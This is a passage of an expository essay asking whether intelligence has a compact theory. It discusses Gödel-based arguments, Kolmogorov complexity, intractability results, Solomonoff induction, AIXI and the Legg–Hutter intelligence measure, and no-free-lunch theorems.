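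Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, spell out the argument in order to reject it. A brain is a finite physical system, and a system of this kind, left to itself, changes according to

$$\psi(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}\,\psi(0),$$

where $\psi(0)$ is its quantum state at the start, $H$ stands for the energy of its parts and their interactions, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. A universal quantum computer can do this calculation to any precision, so it can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith object that the universality principle is a conjecture about physics. Deutsch says he proved it in the 1980s, in a passage of the full essay that a reader quotes in the online discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Deutsch's proof takes quantum theory as given, and no proof can show that nature obeys quantum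 theory everywhere.

Landgrebe and Smith also point out that nobody could find $H$ and $\psi(0)$ for the roughly $10^{26}$ particles of a human brain. This is surely true, but Deutsch claims only that the program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that a brain could be simulable in principle even if nobody could obtain the information needed to simulate it.

The argument gives no reason to think the program is short. A cruder simulation might need only the connections between nerve cells. Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* puts their number at perhaps 100 trillion, which would take 400 terabytes to store at four bytes each. Universality therefore supports the claim that intelligence has a definite structure, but not the claim that a compact theory describes it.

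Deutsch has a separate reason to expect something short. He thinks humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He says perhaps a single idea is missing. But a small change to a long text can have a large effect because of the rest of the text, as when someone deletes "not" from a contract. If Deutsch is right about apes, the DNA argument limits the size of the last step from ape to human, but it leaves open how much complicated machinery that step relied on.

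### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A formal system is a list of axioms with rules of inference so exact that a machine could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement $G$ about whole numbers which is true exactly when $F$ cannot prove it. A consistent $F$ cannot prove $G$, so $G$ is true. In a simplified form, Lucas and Penrose argue as follows:

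1. Suppose that a machine can do all of my mathematical reasoning. Then some formal system $F$ proves exactly the arithmetical statements that I can establish.
2. My reasoning is sound, so $F$ is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, $F$ cannot prove its own statement $G$.
4. I can follow Gödel's argument and see that $G$ is true.
5. So I can establish something that $F$ cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. No machine can do all of my mathematical reasoning.

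The problem is the claim that I can see that $G$ is true. Gödel's argument shows me only that if $F$ is consistent then $G$ is true, and $F$ can prove this conditional too. I go beyond what $F$ can prove only if I can also establish that $F$ is consistent. But $F$ is supposed to contain all my mathematical reasoning, so I would have to prove that my reasoning never leads to a contradiction. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. People are also unreliable judges of their own consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902, while the second volume of the work was in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

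In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what the argument still shows. If I am a machine, I cannot establish both which machine I am and that its reasoning is sound. Gödel's theorem does not rule out that I am a machine that cannot establish which machine it is. Gödel himself allowed that some machine might match human mathematical intuition without anyone being able to prove that it did.

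This weaker conclusion limits what people can prove about a complete description of their own reasoning, but they can still collect ordinary evidence about it. A scientist who copied a mathematician's brain into a computer, and found that the copy produced the same theorems, would have good grounds for saying which machine the mathematician was. The conclusion leaves even more room for general principles, because someone can learn how mathematicians search for proofs without a list of everything one of them could ever prove.

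If Lucas and Penrose were right, the mind would have no definite structure in the sense of a procedure that a computer could follow, but it might still have laws. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows human thought to be a computation in some sense, but not one that ordinary computers can carry out. Penrose looks for its basis in undiscovered physics.

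### Whether a brain can describe itself

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order* (1952) that no brain can fully explain itself. He saw explaining as a kind of classifying, and held that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than those objects. Simple counting supports him. A panel of 10 switches has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings. A device that reacts differently to each setting needs at least 1,024 states, and more if it also has to do anything else. A brain therefore cannot hold a complete, up-to-date record of its own state and still have room to think about it.

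Describing how something is built is easier than recording what it is doing at each moment. A program can print its own complete text if it includes a passage that it uses twice, first as instructions to follow and then as text to copy. So a system can contain a full description of its own design, and a brain can also keep part of the description on paper. Hayek distinguished an explanation of the mind in full detail from an "explanation of the principle", and thought only the first was impossible.

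John von Neumann used the same copying trick in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, to show how a machine could build copies of itself. He also raised a more serious doubt about a compact theory. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealised nerve cells can do anything that people can describe completely and exactly in words. Von Neumann asked how many words that would take. Anyone can define a triangle in one sentence, but people also recognise triangles that are crooked, half drawn or merely suggested by three dots. He suspected that the simplest exact description of this ability might be a diagram of the connections in the visual part of the brain. Almost thirty years later, Marr called this kind of account a Type 2 theory.

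Von Neumann suggested this as a possibility but did not prove it. Modern networks that recognise objects in photographs give the idea some support, because they contain millions of weights. But a few pages of code can produce those weights when given the photographs. Whether the ability has a short description therefore depends on whether the description must include the photographs, and a theory of how brains learn to see would presumably not have to include everything they have seen.

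### Rules without short cuts

Theorems about how fast programs can run are easy to mistake for limits on understanding. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program. Let $T_i(n)$ be the number of steps that program $i$ takes on input $n$. Blum showed how to construct a function for which every program $i$ has a rival $j$ that computes the same function and satisfies

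$$2^{T_j(n)} \le T_i(n)$$

for all but a finite number of inputs. Where the original takes about a million steps, the rival takes at most 20. It has a faster rival in turn, and so on without end. (The theorem holds for improvements much larger than this, too.)

Salamon and colleagues take Blum's work to suggest that the fastest way to predict some physical processes may be to let them run. The speed-up theorem alone does not imply this, and in a way it suggests the opposite, since the programs in it can always be made faster. Blum's later result, that no mechanical procedure can reliably find such improvements, is closer to their reading. Neither result rules out principles of intelligence. The function Blum built specially for his proof has no fastest program, but a mathematician can define it in a page or so. If planning were like this, there would be no best possible planner, but people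 might still understand very well how planners work.

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility comes nearer to the worry that Salamon and colleagues describe. A process is irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to follow its rules step by step. His favourite example is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that changes according to the rule

$$x_i' = x_{i-1} \oplus (x_i \lor x_{i+1}).$$

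A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of these conditions held on the previous step: its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was 1. A single 1 surrounded by zeros grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111. After a few hundred steps, much of the pattern looks random. Nobody has found a way to work out the middle cell after a billion steps that is substantially quicker than running the rule, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

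The rule fits on one line, so anyone who knows it knows the principle behind the whole pattern but has no quick way to predict the details. Intelligence could be irreducible in this way and still have a compact theory, though we could not use that theory to predict what a particular person will do on a given day.

Wolfram also gives a reason to expect that intelligence has more regularity than this pattern. Brains have to make decisions without fully simulating the world, and he says they can because every irreducible process also contains "pockets of reducibility", regular features that allow a short cut. He describes scientific progress as the discovery of more of these pockets. But he also points out that human languages have about 30,000 common words, while a trained neural network can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of which match no human word. He asks whether these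 concepts would be useful outside that one network. If each were a separate trick for a separate pocket, a full account of the network would be a very long list, and intelligence, like the phone book, would have no much shorter description.

### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith think the obstacle is much more general. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. In their view, nobody can adequately model a complex system, meaning one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. They count human beings, all other organisms and even inanimate nature as complex systems. They conclude that no computer will ever have general intelligence.

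The mathematical part of their case is about ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one long run of it has the same average as many separate runs at a single moment:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X].$$

They illustrate what happens when this fails with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players should grow by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round. If everybody starts with £100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,000, because a few players win enormous amounts, while the typical player has about 50 pence.

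The usual mathematical guarantees of a neural network's performance hold only if future examples come from the same distribution as the examples it learned from. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike those in any training data. If they are right, good results on past examples don't guarantee good results on new ones.

This seems right about the guarantees, but a system without a guarantee of success may still succeed. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they are strict materialists, so they agree that a physical process does this. They answer that nobody can obtain a model of that process. But evolution produced brains without a model of it, and engineers who train a network don't start from a model of the brain either.

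Landgrebe and Smith's own example counts against the claim that mathematics cannot deal with non-ergodic processes. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet two numbers and a coin describe it completely. They reply that it is too simple to represent real complex systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity must put those systems beyond mathematics. Their inclusion of inanimate nature is also hard to reconcile with astronomers' success in predicting eclipses centuries ahead. Landgrebe and Smith say only that nobody can model the total behaviour of a complex system. They allow partial models, and a principle of intelligence would be one.

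Landgrebe and Smith also examine the tests on which language models score highly. Many of these tests are flawed, and some of their questions have leaked into the training data. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests don't prove machines incapable of anything, but they expect better tests to show machines failing on sequences of words absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since language models routinely answer questions that nobody has asked in those words before. They would have to define novelty more strictly before anyone could test their prediction.

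### Proving that no short description exists

A proof that intelligence has no compact theory would face an obstacle that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin found in the early 1970s. The obstacle concerns Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a piece of data $x$.

We can often show easily that a string has a short description. If a 500-bit program prints $x$, then $K(x)$ is at most 500, and anybody can check this by running the program. But Chaitin proved that for any formal system $F$ that proves only true statements, there is a number $N$ such that $F$ cannot prove $K(x) > N$ for any particular $x$.

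The proof is short enough to give here. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in $F$, one after another, until it finds one that ends in a statement of the form "$K(x) > N$". The program then prints that $x$ and stops. It has to contain the rules of $F$, the instructions for the search and the number $N$, so its length is roughly

$$c + \log_2 N$$

bits, where $c$ covers everything except $N$. Suppose $c$ is 10,000 and $N$ is 11,000. The program is then about 10,014 bits long. If $F$ contained a proof that some $x$ needs more than 11,000 bits, this program would find the proof and print $x$ using only 10,014 bits. $F$ would have proved something false. So $F$ contains no such proof.

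Almost all long strings are patternless, in the sense that no program much shorter than the string can produce it, but beyond a fixed length $F$ cannot prove this of any particular string. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

This looks like a mathematical version of Marr's point that a failed search for a theory doesn't show that none exists. But it supports him only partly, because Chaitin's theorem is about programs that reproduce every bit of the data, which a theory of intelligence need not do. A brain might contain a vast amount of patternless detail, such as the memory of thousands of faces, and still work on a few principles. Even if somebody could prove that the brain's exact description must be long, that would not refute those principles.

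Chaitin's theorem also does not restrict evidence that falls short of proof. People can be practically certain that no short program generates a record of a million coin tosses, even though they cannot prove it. Scientists who deny that intelligence has a compact theory would rely on such evidence.

The obstacle disappears if the program has to finish within a fixed time, which is a reasonable restriction because a theory is little use if its predictions take longer than the age of the universe. A researcher could in principle run every program of up to 1,000 bits for a trillion steps and see whether any of them prints the data. This search could establish that none of them does, but with about $2 \times 10^{301}$ programs to try, it would be hopelessly long unless someone knew a better method.

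### The difficulty of inferring a theory from behaviour

In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) asked whether there could be a better way. They imagined a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has a table of what some creature does in many situations, with no measurement errors. She wants a description of a function that agrees with every entry in the table and is no longer than some limit $K$. The description has a limit because an explanation has to fit into an article or a book.

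If her explanations can be any length, the problem is uncomputable for some of the languages in which she might write them, which means that no procedure solves it in every case, however long it runs. With a limit on length, the problem is computable but still intractable. No procedure can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the amount of data. Like most intractability results, this one assumes that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Rich and colleagues illustrate the difference between computable and tractable with a procedure that takes $2^n$ steps for $n$ observations. For 100 observations it needs about $10^{30}$ steps, whereas fewer than $10^{18}$ seconds have passed since the universe began.

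Dr Conjectura would still recognise a good explanation if she came across one, because she can quickly check whether it agrees with the table. The same results hold when she looks for an algorithm instead of a function, and the search remains intractable even if her explanation only has to fit half the data. Rich and colleagues conclude that no fixed method can replace scientific judgment, but they do not call cognitive science hopeless. They advise researchers to tolerate many different approaches.

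Their results give Marr's asymmetry a second form, in which a theory is hard to find but easy to recognise. If they apply to real research, they are a reason to think past searches for a compact theory had a poor chance of success. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, similarly argues that computational complexity may help explain why neuroscientists have found so few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour.

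Unlike Dr Conjectura, who receives a finished table, real scientists can choose what to observe next and can look inside the creature. Rich and colleagues report that her problem stays hard even when the creature is a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. But Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can identify any finite automaton efficiently if it may choose the inputs and receives a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong theory. Rich and colleagues are right that noise and missing data would make the scientist's task harder, but a well-chosen experiment can make it much easier.

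### Worst cases and real ones

Results like these are about the worst case. A problem is intractable if every method is inefficient on at least some examples of it. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in this sense if the usual assumption holds. But David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points from a computer chip design and proved that none was shorter. The number of possible routes has hundreds of thousands of digits, but real layouts have structure that good methods can use.

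Some problems that are hard in the worst case are easy in most cases, while others are hard in nearly every case. Cryptographers rely on problems believed to be of the second kind. Intelligence could be of either kind, so anyone who wants to apply a worst-case theorem to the mind has to show that the mind is one of the hard cases.

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that it is intractable to create systems with human-like or human-level cognition. Any systems that engineers build in the near future are therefore "at best decoys", and mistaking them for minds distorts our picture of human thought. They don't deny that thinking is a form of computation, and want AI to return to its earlier role as a source of theories about it.

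Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out their proof and explains why he thinks it fails. An engineer receives examples of situations and of what humans did in them, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The engineer has to find an algorithm $A$, no longer than a given limit, that behaves like a human at least slightly more often than chance:

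$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ is the subset a human might show in situation $s$, and the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as the size $n$ of the situations grows, but only slowly.

Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could always do this could also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, someone is given examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and is told that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They have to work out which is true. This matters for whether intelligence has a compact theory because, in the worst case, data with a perfect short theory can be practically impossible to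 tell from data with no useful short theory.

Guerzhoy objects that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones where a scrambling function from cryptography produces the answers. The proof shows that no method can learn all such distributions, which computer scientists already knew. It leaves open whether some method can learn the distribution of human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and the images people see have regularities.

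He supports this by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that no network can learn to classify the pictures in the ImageNet collection, which networks have been doing since 2012. The proof would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which only requires computing the average brightness and comparing it with 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

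This objection looks decisive against the proof as Guerzhoy presents it, though he acknowledges that it does not show human-like cognition is easy to learn. Defenders could try to repair the proof by finding human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher, such as encrypting messages with pencil and paper. Guerzhoy answers that this task may be much easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps, and impossible to learn if they leave out a secret key, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no bias suits every problem, but one bias may suit human behaviour very well. Children learn to talk and reason from a limited number of examples, presumably because their brains have such a bias.

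In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from the fact that people exist. If physical processes on earth produced creatures that can talk, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard, or something exponentially unlikely happened. A less dramatic explanation is that producing them was an easy case of a generally hard problem, or a moderately hard problem for which evolution had enough time. He gives a similar answer to Fodor's doubt about how people find relevant facts. The general problem may be intractable, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly.

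### The difficulty of finding circuits

Researchers who study trained neural networks can inspect every weight, so they don't have to guess from behaviour. In mechanistic interpretability, they often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out some task by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham precisely defined many questions about circuits in a simple type of network and worked out how hard each one is to answer. Many are intractable, and some remain so even if an approximate answer is enough.

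A network with 1,000 units has about $10^{301}$ possible subsets of units, so nobody can find the smallest working circuit by trying them all. Someone with access to the weights knows what the network contains, but still has too many subsets to try. A mind stored in a file may therefore not be much easier to understand than a brain.

Adolfi and his colleagues also found more modest questions that are tractable and still useful. Researchers may not need the smallest circuit, since they can understand one that has a few unnecessary parts. These are also worst-case results, so the hard examples may look nothing like the networks that training produces. Researchers can take trained networks apart to find out whether they are easy cases. Work on automated methods continues, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, aims to find circuits with provable guarantees.

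## The mathematics of intelligence that already exists

The theorems of Gödel and Chaitin limit what people can prove about minds. Since the 1960s, other mathematicians have tried to define what a perfect mind would do, and their definitions are exact and fit on a page. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the earliest definition, by Ray Solomonoff, as progress science has already made in understanding intelligence. It is less clear how much a definition of perfect thinking explains about minds with limited time and memory.

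### Solomonoff's predictor

If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to 4, and then gives 58. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this example to show that data alone never determine what comes next. People answer 10 because they prefer the simpler rule. Philosophers call this preference Occam's razor, and Solomonoff gave it a mathematical form in 1964.

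His method predicts the next bit of a string in four steps:

1. Take every program that some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine, could run. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from.
2. Give a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$.
3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 next, and do the same for those that print 0. The two totals give the odds.

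In symbols,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}, \qquad M(1 \mid x) = \frac{M(x1)}{M(x)},$$

where $x$ is the data so far, $U$ is the reference machine, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1. The weight of a program is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit.

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the shorter one starts with 1,024 times the weight. Suppose the 10-bit program prints 0101… forever, while the 20-bit program prints the same first 100 bits and then only ones. Both fit the first 100 bits. If they were the only candidates, the probability that the alternation continues would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. But if bit 101 is a 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the weight.

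*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) traces half of Solomonoff's method to Epicurus, who advised people to keep every theory that fits the evidence. If a watch shows one o'clock, it may be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. Epicurus's rule gives no reason to prefer the first explanation. Solomonoff's method keeps both but gives more weight to the simpler one.

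The method makes a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a program of $K$ bits generates the data and the predictor always bets on the more probable bit. $M$ gives the true sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, because that program alone contributes that much. Each time the predictor is wrong, the bit that occurred had a probability of at most one half, so the probability $M$ gives the data so far falls by at least half. This can happen at most $K$ times, because the probability never falls below $2^{-K}$. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence.

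A similar result holds when chance affects the data. If $\mu$ is the true probability of each outcome, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_a \left(\sqrt{M(a\mid x_{<t})} - \sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\right)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the data before step $t$, $a$ runs through the possible next symbols, $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the data that $\mu$ might produce, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total error over infinitely many steps is at most 693. Because the errors are positive and their sum is finite, they must shrink towards zero, so the predictions approach the true probabilities.

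The bound assumes only that $\mu$ is computable, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* stresses, and nobody needs to know what $\mu$ is. This is the claim of definite structure, applied to the world instead of the mind. But the bound does not limit when the mistakes occur. The last one could come after a billion correct predictions, and a limit of 1,000 mistakes is useless to someone predicting only 500 bits.

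### Approximating the ideal

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because neither $M$ nor Kolmogorov complexity is computable. A program that has printed nothing for a year may be about to print the next bit or may be stuck for ever, and there is no general way to tell which. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) notes that Kolmogorov complexity is computable in the limit, which means that a machine can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have.

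Engineers might therefore hope to come close. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs so that they would imitate Solomonoff's predictor. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a reason for caution. If $\eta$ is the average gap between the imitation and the ideal, the extra prediction error in a particular environment can be of the order of

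$$\eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}.$$

With a gap of one in a million and an environment that takes 40 bits to describe, that comes to about a million.

The proof uses a predictor that copies the ideal one except after certain openings, where it predicts badly. The ideal predictor assigns these openings very low probability, so the errors hardly affect average performance, but some environments always begin with one of them. An imitation that looks nearly perfect on average can therefore fail badly in a particular environment, though this is another worst-case result.

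### AIXI and the measurement of intelligence

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of each series of percepts for any series of actions. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it mixes all the computable ones, giving the simpler ones more weight:

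$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. Its value in an environment is the reward it can expect there,

$$V_\nu^\pi = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t r_t\right], \qquad \Gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t,$$

where the numbers $\gamma_t$ determine how much rewards at different times count. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture:

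$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi V_\xi^\pi.$$

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The score adds up the agent's performance across all these environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score because Legg and Hutter based the measure on its equations.

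They checked whether the measure ranks a few simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all others. An agent that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both, because almost every environment has some regularity that such a record can exploit. But this agent fails on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small immediate reward, while climbing gives none until the ride down, which gives sixteen times the reward that resting would give at that moment. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs to get the larger reward.

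The measure rewards good judgment more than good luck. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner points to a $10 note and asks "Yes or No?". Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note, and the game repeats with another. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player has learned to say "Yes", but does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it in round 13. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say "No" in that round and survive.

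No agent's exact score is computable, since the formula contains $K$. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure only asymptotically computable and say building a practical test from it is not straightforward. Others dispute the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

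### How AIXI can go wrong

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. This matters little for Solomonoff's predictor. If a 500-bit translator lets one reference machine run another's programs, changing machines adds at most 500 mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no such bound.

They chose an arbitrary policy and designed a reference machine on which AIXI would follow it. On this machine, a very short program produces a "hell" environment, which behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy but gives no reward after a single departure. Suppose this gives hell a hundred times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments. A departure that would earn the maximum reward of 1 in the ordinary mixture is worth $1/101$, or about 0.01, because the agent assigns hell a probability of $100/101$. If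 the policy itself earns more than that, AIXI never departs from it.

In one example, the agent earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI follows the policy and earns an average of 1/3, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. It never learns that hell is imaginary, because both hypotheses predict exactly the same percepts as long as it obeys the policy. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad start because every new bit tests its predictions, whereas AIXI gets evidence only about the actions it takes.

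The measure of intelligence has the same weakness. Leike and Hutter prove that, for some choice of reference machine, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can, and that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish it from other policies. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

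Excluding the rigged machine as unnatural requires a test of which machines are natural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests that a machine is natural if some agreed standard machine can imitate it with a short translator, but admits that there is no agreed standard. Even with one, the test would not exclude every bad machine. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the rigged machine in the example above needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. For an ordinary machine to imitate the rigged one, the translator has to contain little more than a description of the ordinary machine and of the policy, which is short if the policy is to do nothing.

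Tor Lattimore had proposed a different repair in 2013, which adds occasional exploration to the agent's behaviour. The agent then eventually does well on average in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and it also counts as doing well if it falls into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference. Limiting AIXI's computing resources does not remove the dependence on the reference machine. Hutter had proposed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a reference machine that stops AIXItl from taking any action at all.

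### Agents that are part of the world

AIXI is also separate from the world it acts on, exchanging signals with an environment that contains neither its hardware nor anything like it. This causes a logical problem when two such agents interact. A learner of this kind can identify the true environment only if it gives that environment some weight at the start, a condition researchers call the grain of truth. AIXI gives weight only to computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is not computable, so AIXI's hypotheses do not include the true one.

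*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses such faults, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a replacement. The new agent starts with a distribution over whole universes, again favouring simple ones, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. The paper uses a reflective oracle to let such agents reason about each other without contradiction. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult it, and it avoids paradoxes by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false. With this device, the agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, and each can model the others modelling it, to any depth.

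*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to pursue any continuous utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each possible history, because rewards are a narrow way to describe an agent's goals. This raises the question of how to value a history that stops. In AIXI's mathematics, the probabilities of the next percept can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall can be read as the chance that the agent dies. The paper works out the consequences of this reading and proves that the generalised agent still has an optimal policy.

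This work makes the ideal more coherent but no easier to run. A reflective oracle is itself uncomputable, so a theory that needs one doesn't describe a machine anyone could build.

### What an ideal explains about limited minds

Salamon and colleagues point out that fully general learning algorithms fit easily into 100 lines of Python. They also mention a 2002 algorithm by Hutter that solves any well-defined problem in at most 5 times the best running time that anyone could prove for any method, plus a constant. But the constant is so large that the algorithm is useless in practice.

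Like exhaustive search in chess, AIXI and these algorithms consider every possibility. A good player considers only a few promising moves, and the theory people want would explain how she finds them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, does not count AIXI as the theory scientists are looking for.

The ideal is still useful for stating what limited minds are trying to do. During training, engineers adjust a language model to give a higher probability to the text that comes next, and the usual measure of its error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability. The proof that Solomonoff's predictor makes few mistakes depends on a bound on the sum of the same quantity. In Marr's terms, Solomonoff supplied a theory of what a predictor computes and why, but the mathematics does not supply the efficient algorithm that Salamon and colleagues' definition of intelligibility requires.

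### No free lunch

An efficient learner cannot consider every hypothesis, so it has to favour some patterns over others. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that no such preference is best in general. To see why, suppose that there are four yes-or-no questions, that the first two answers are both 1, and that three learners each guess the other two. The table shows how many guesses each learner gets right in each possible case.

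| Last two answers | "Same again" guesses 1, 1 | "One of each" guesses 1, 0 | "Time for a change" guesses 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every learner, however clever, gets half the answers right on average. The theorems extend this to learners and problems of any size.

The conclusion depends on treating the cases as equally likely. If the first row has a probability of one half and the others one sixth each, the expected number of correct answers is about 1.33 for "Same again", 1 for "One of each", and 0.67 for "Time for a change". Solomonoff's weights have a similar effect because they make regular continuations more probable than irregular ones.

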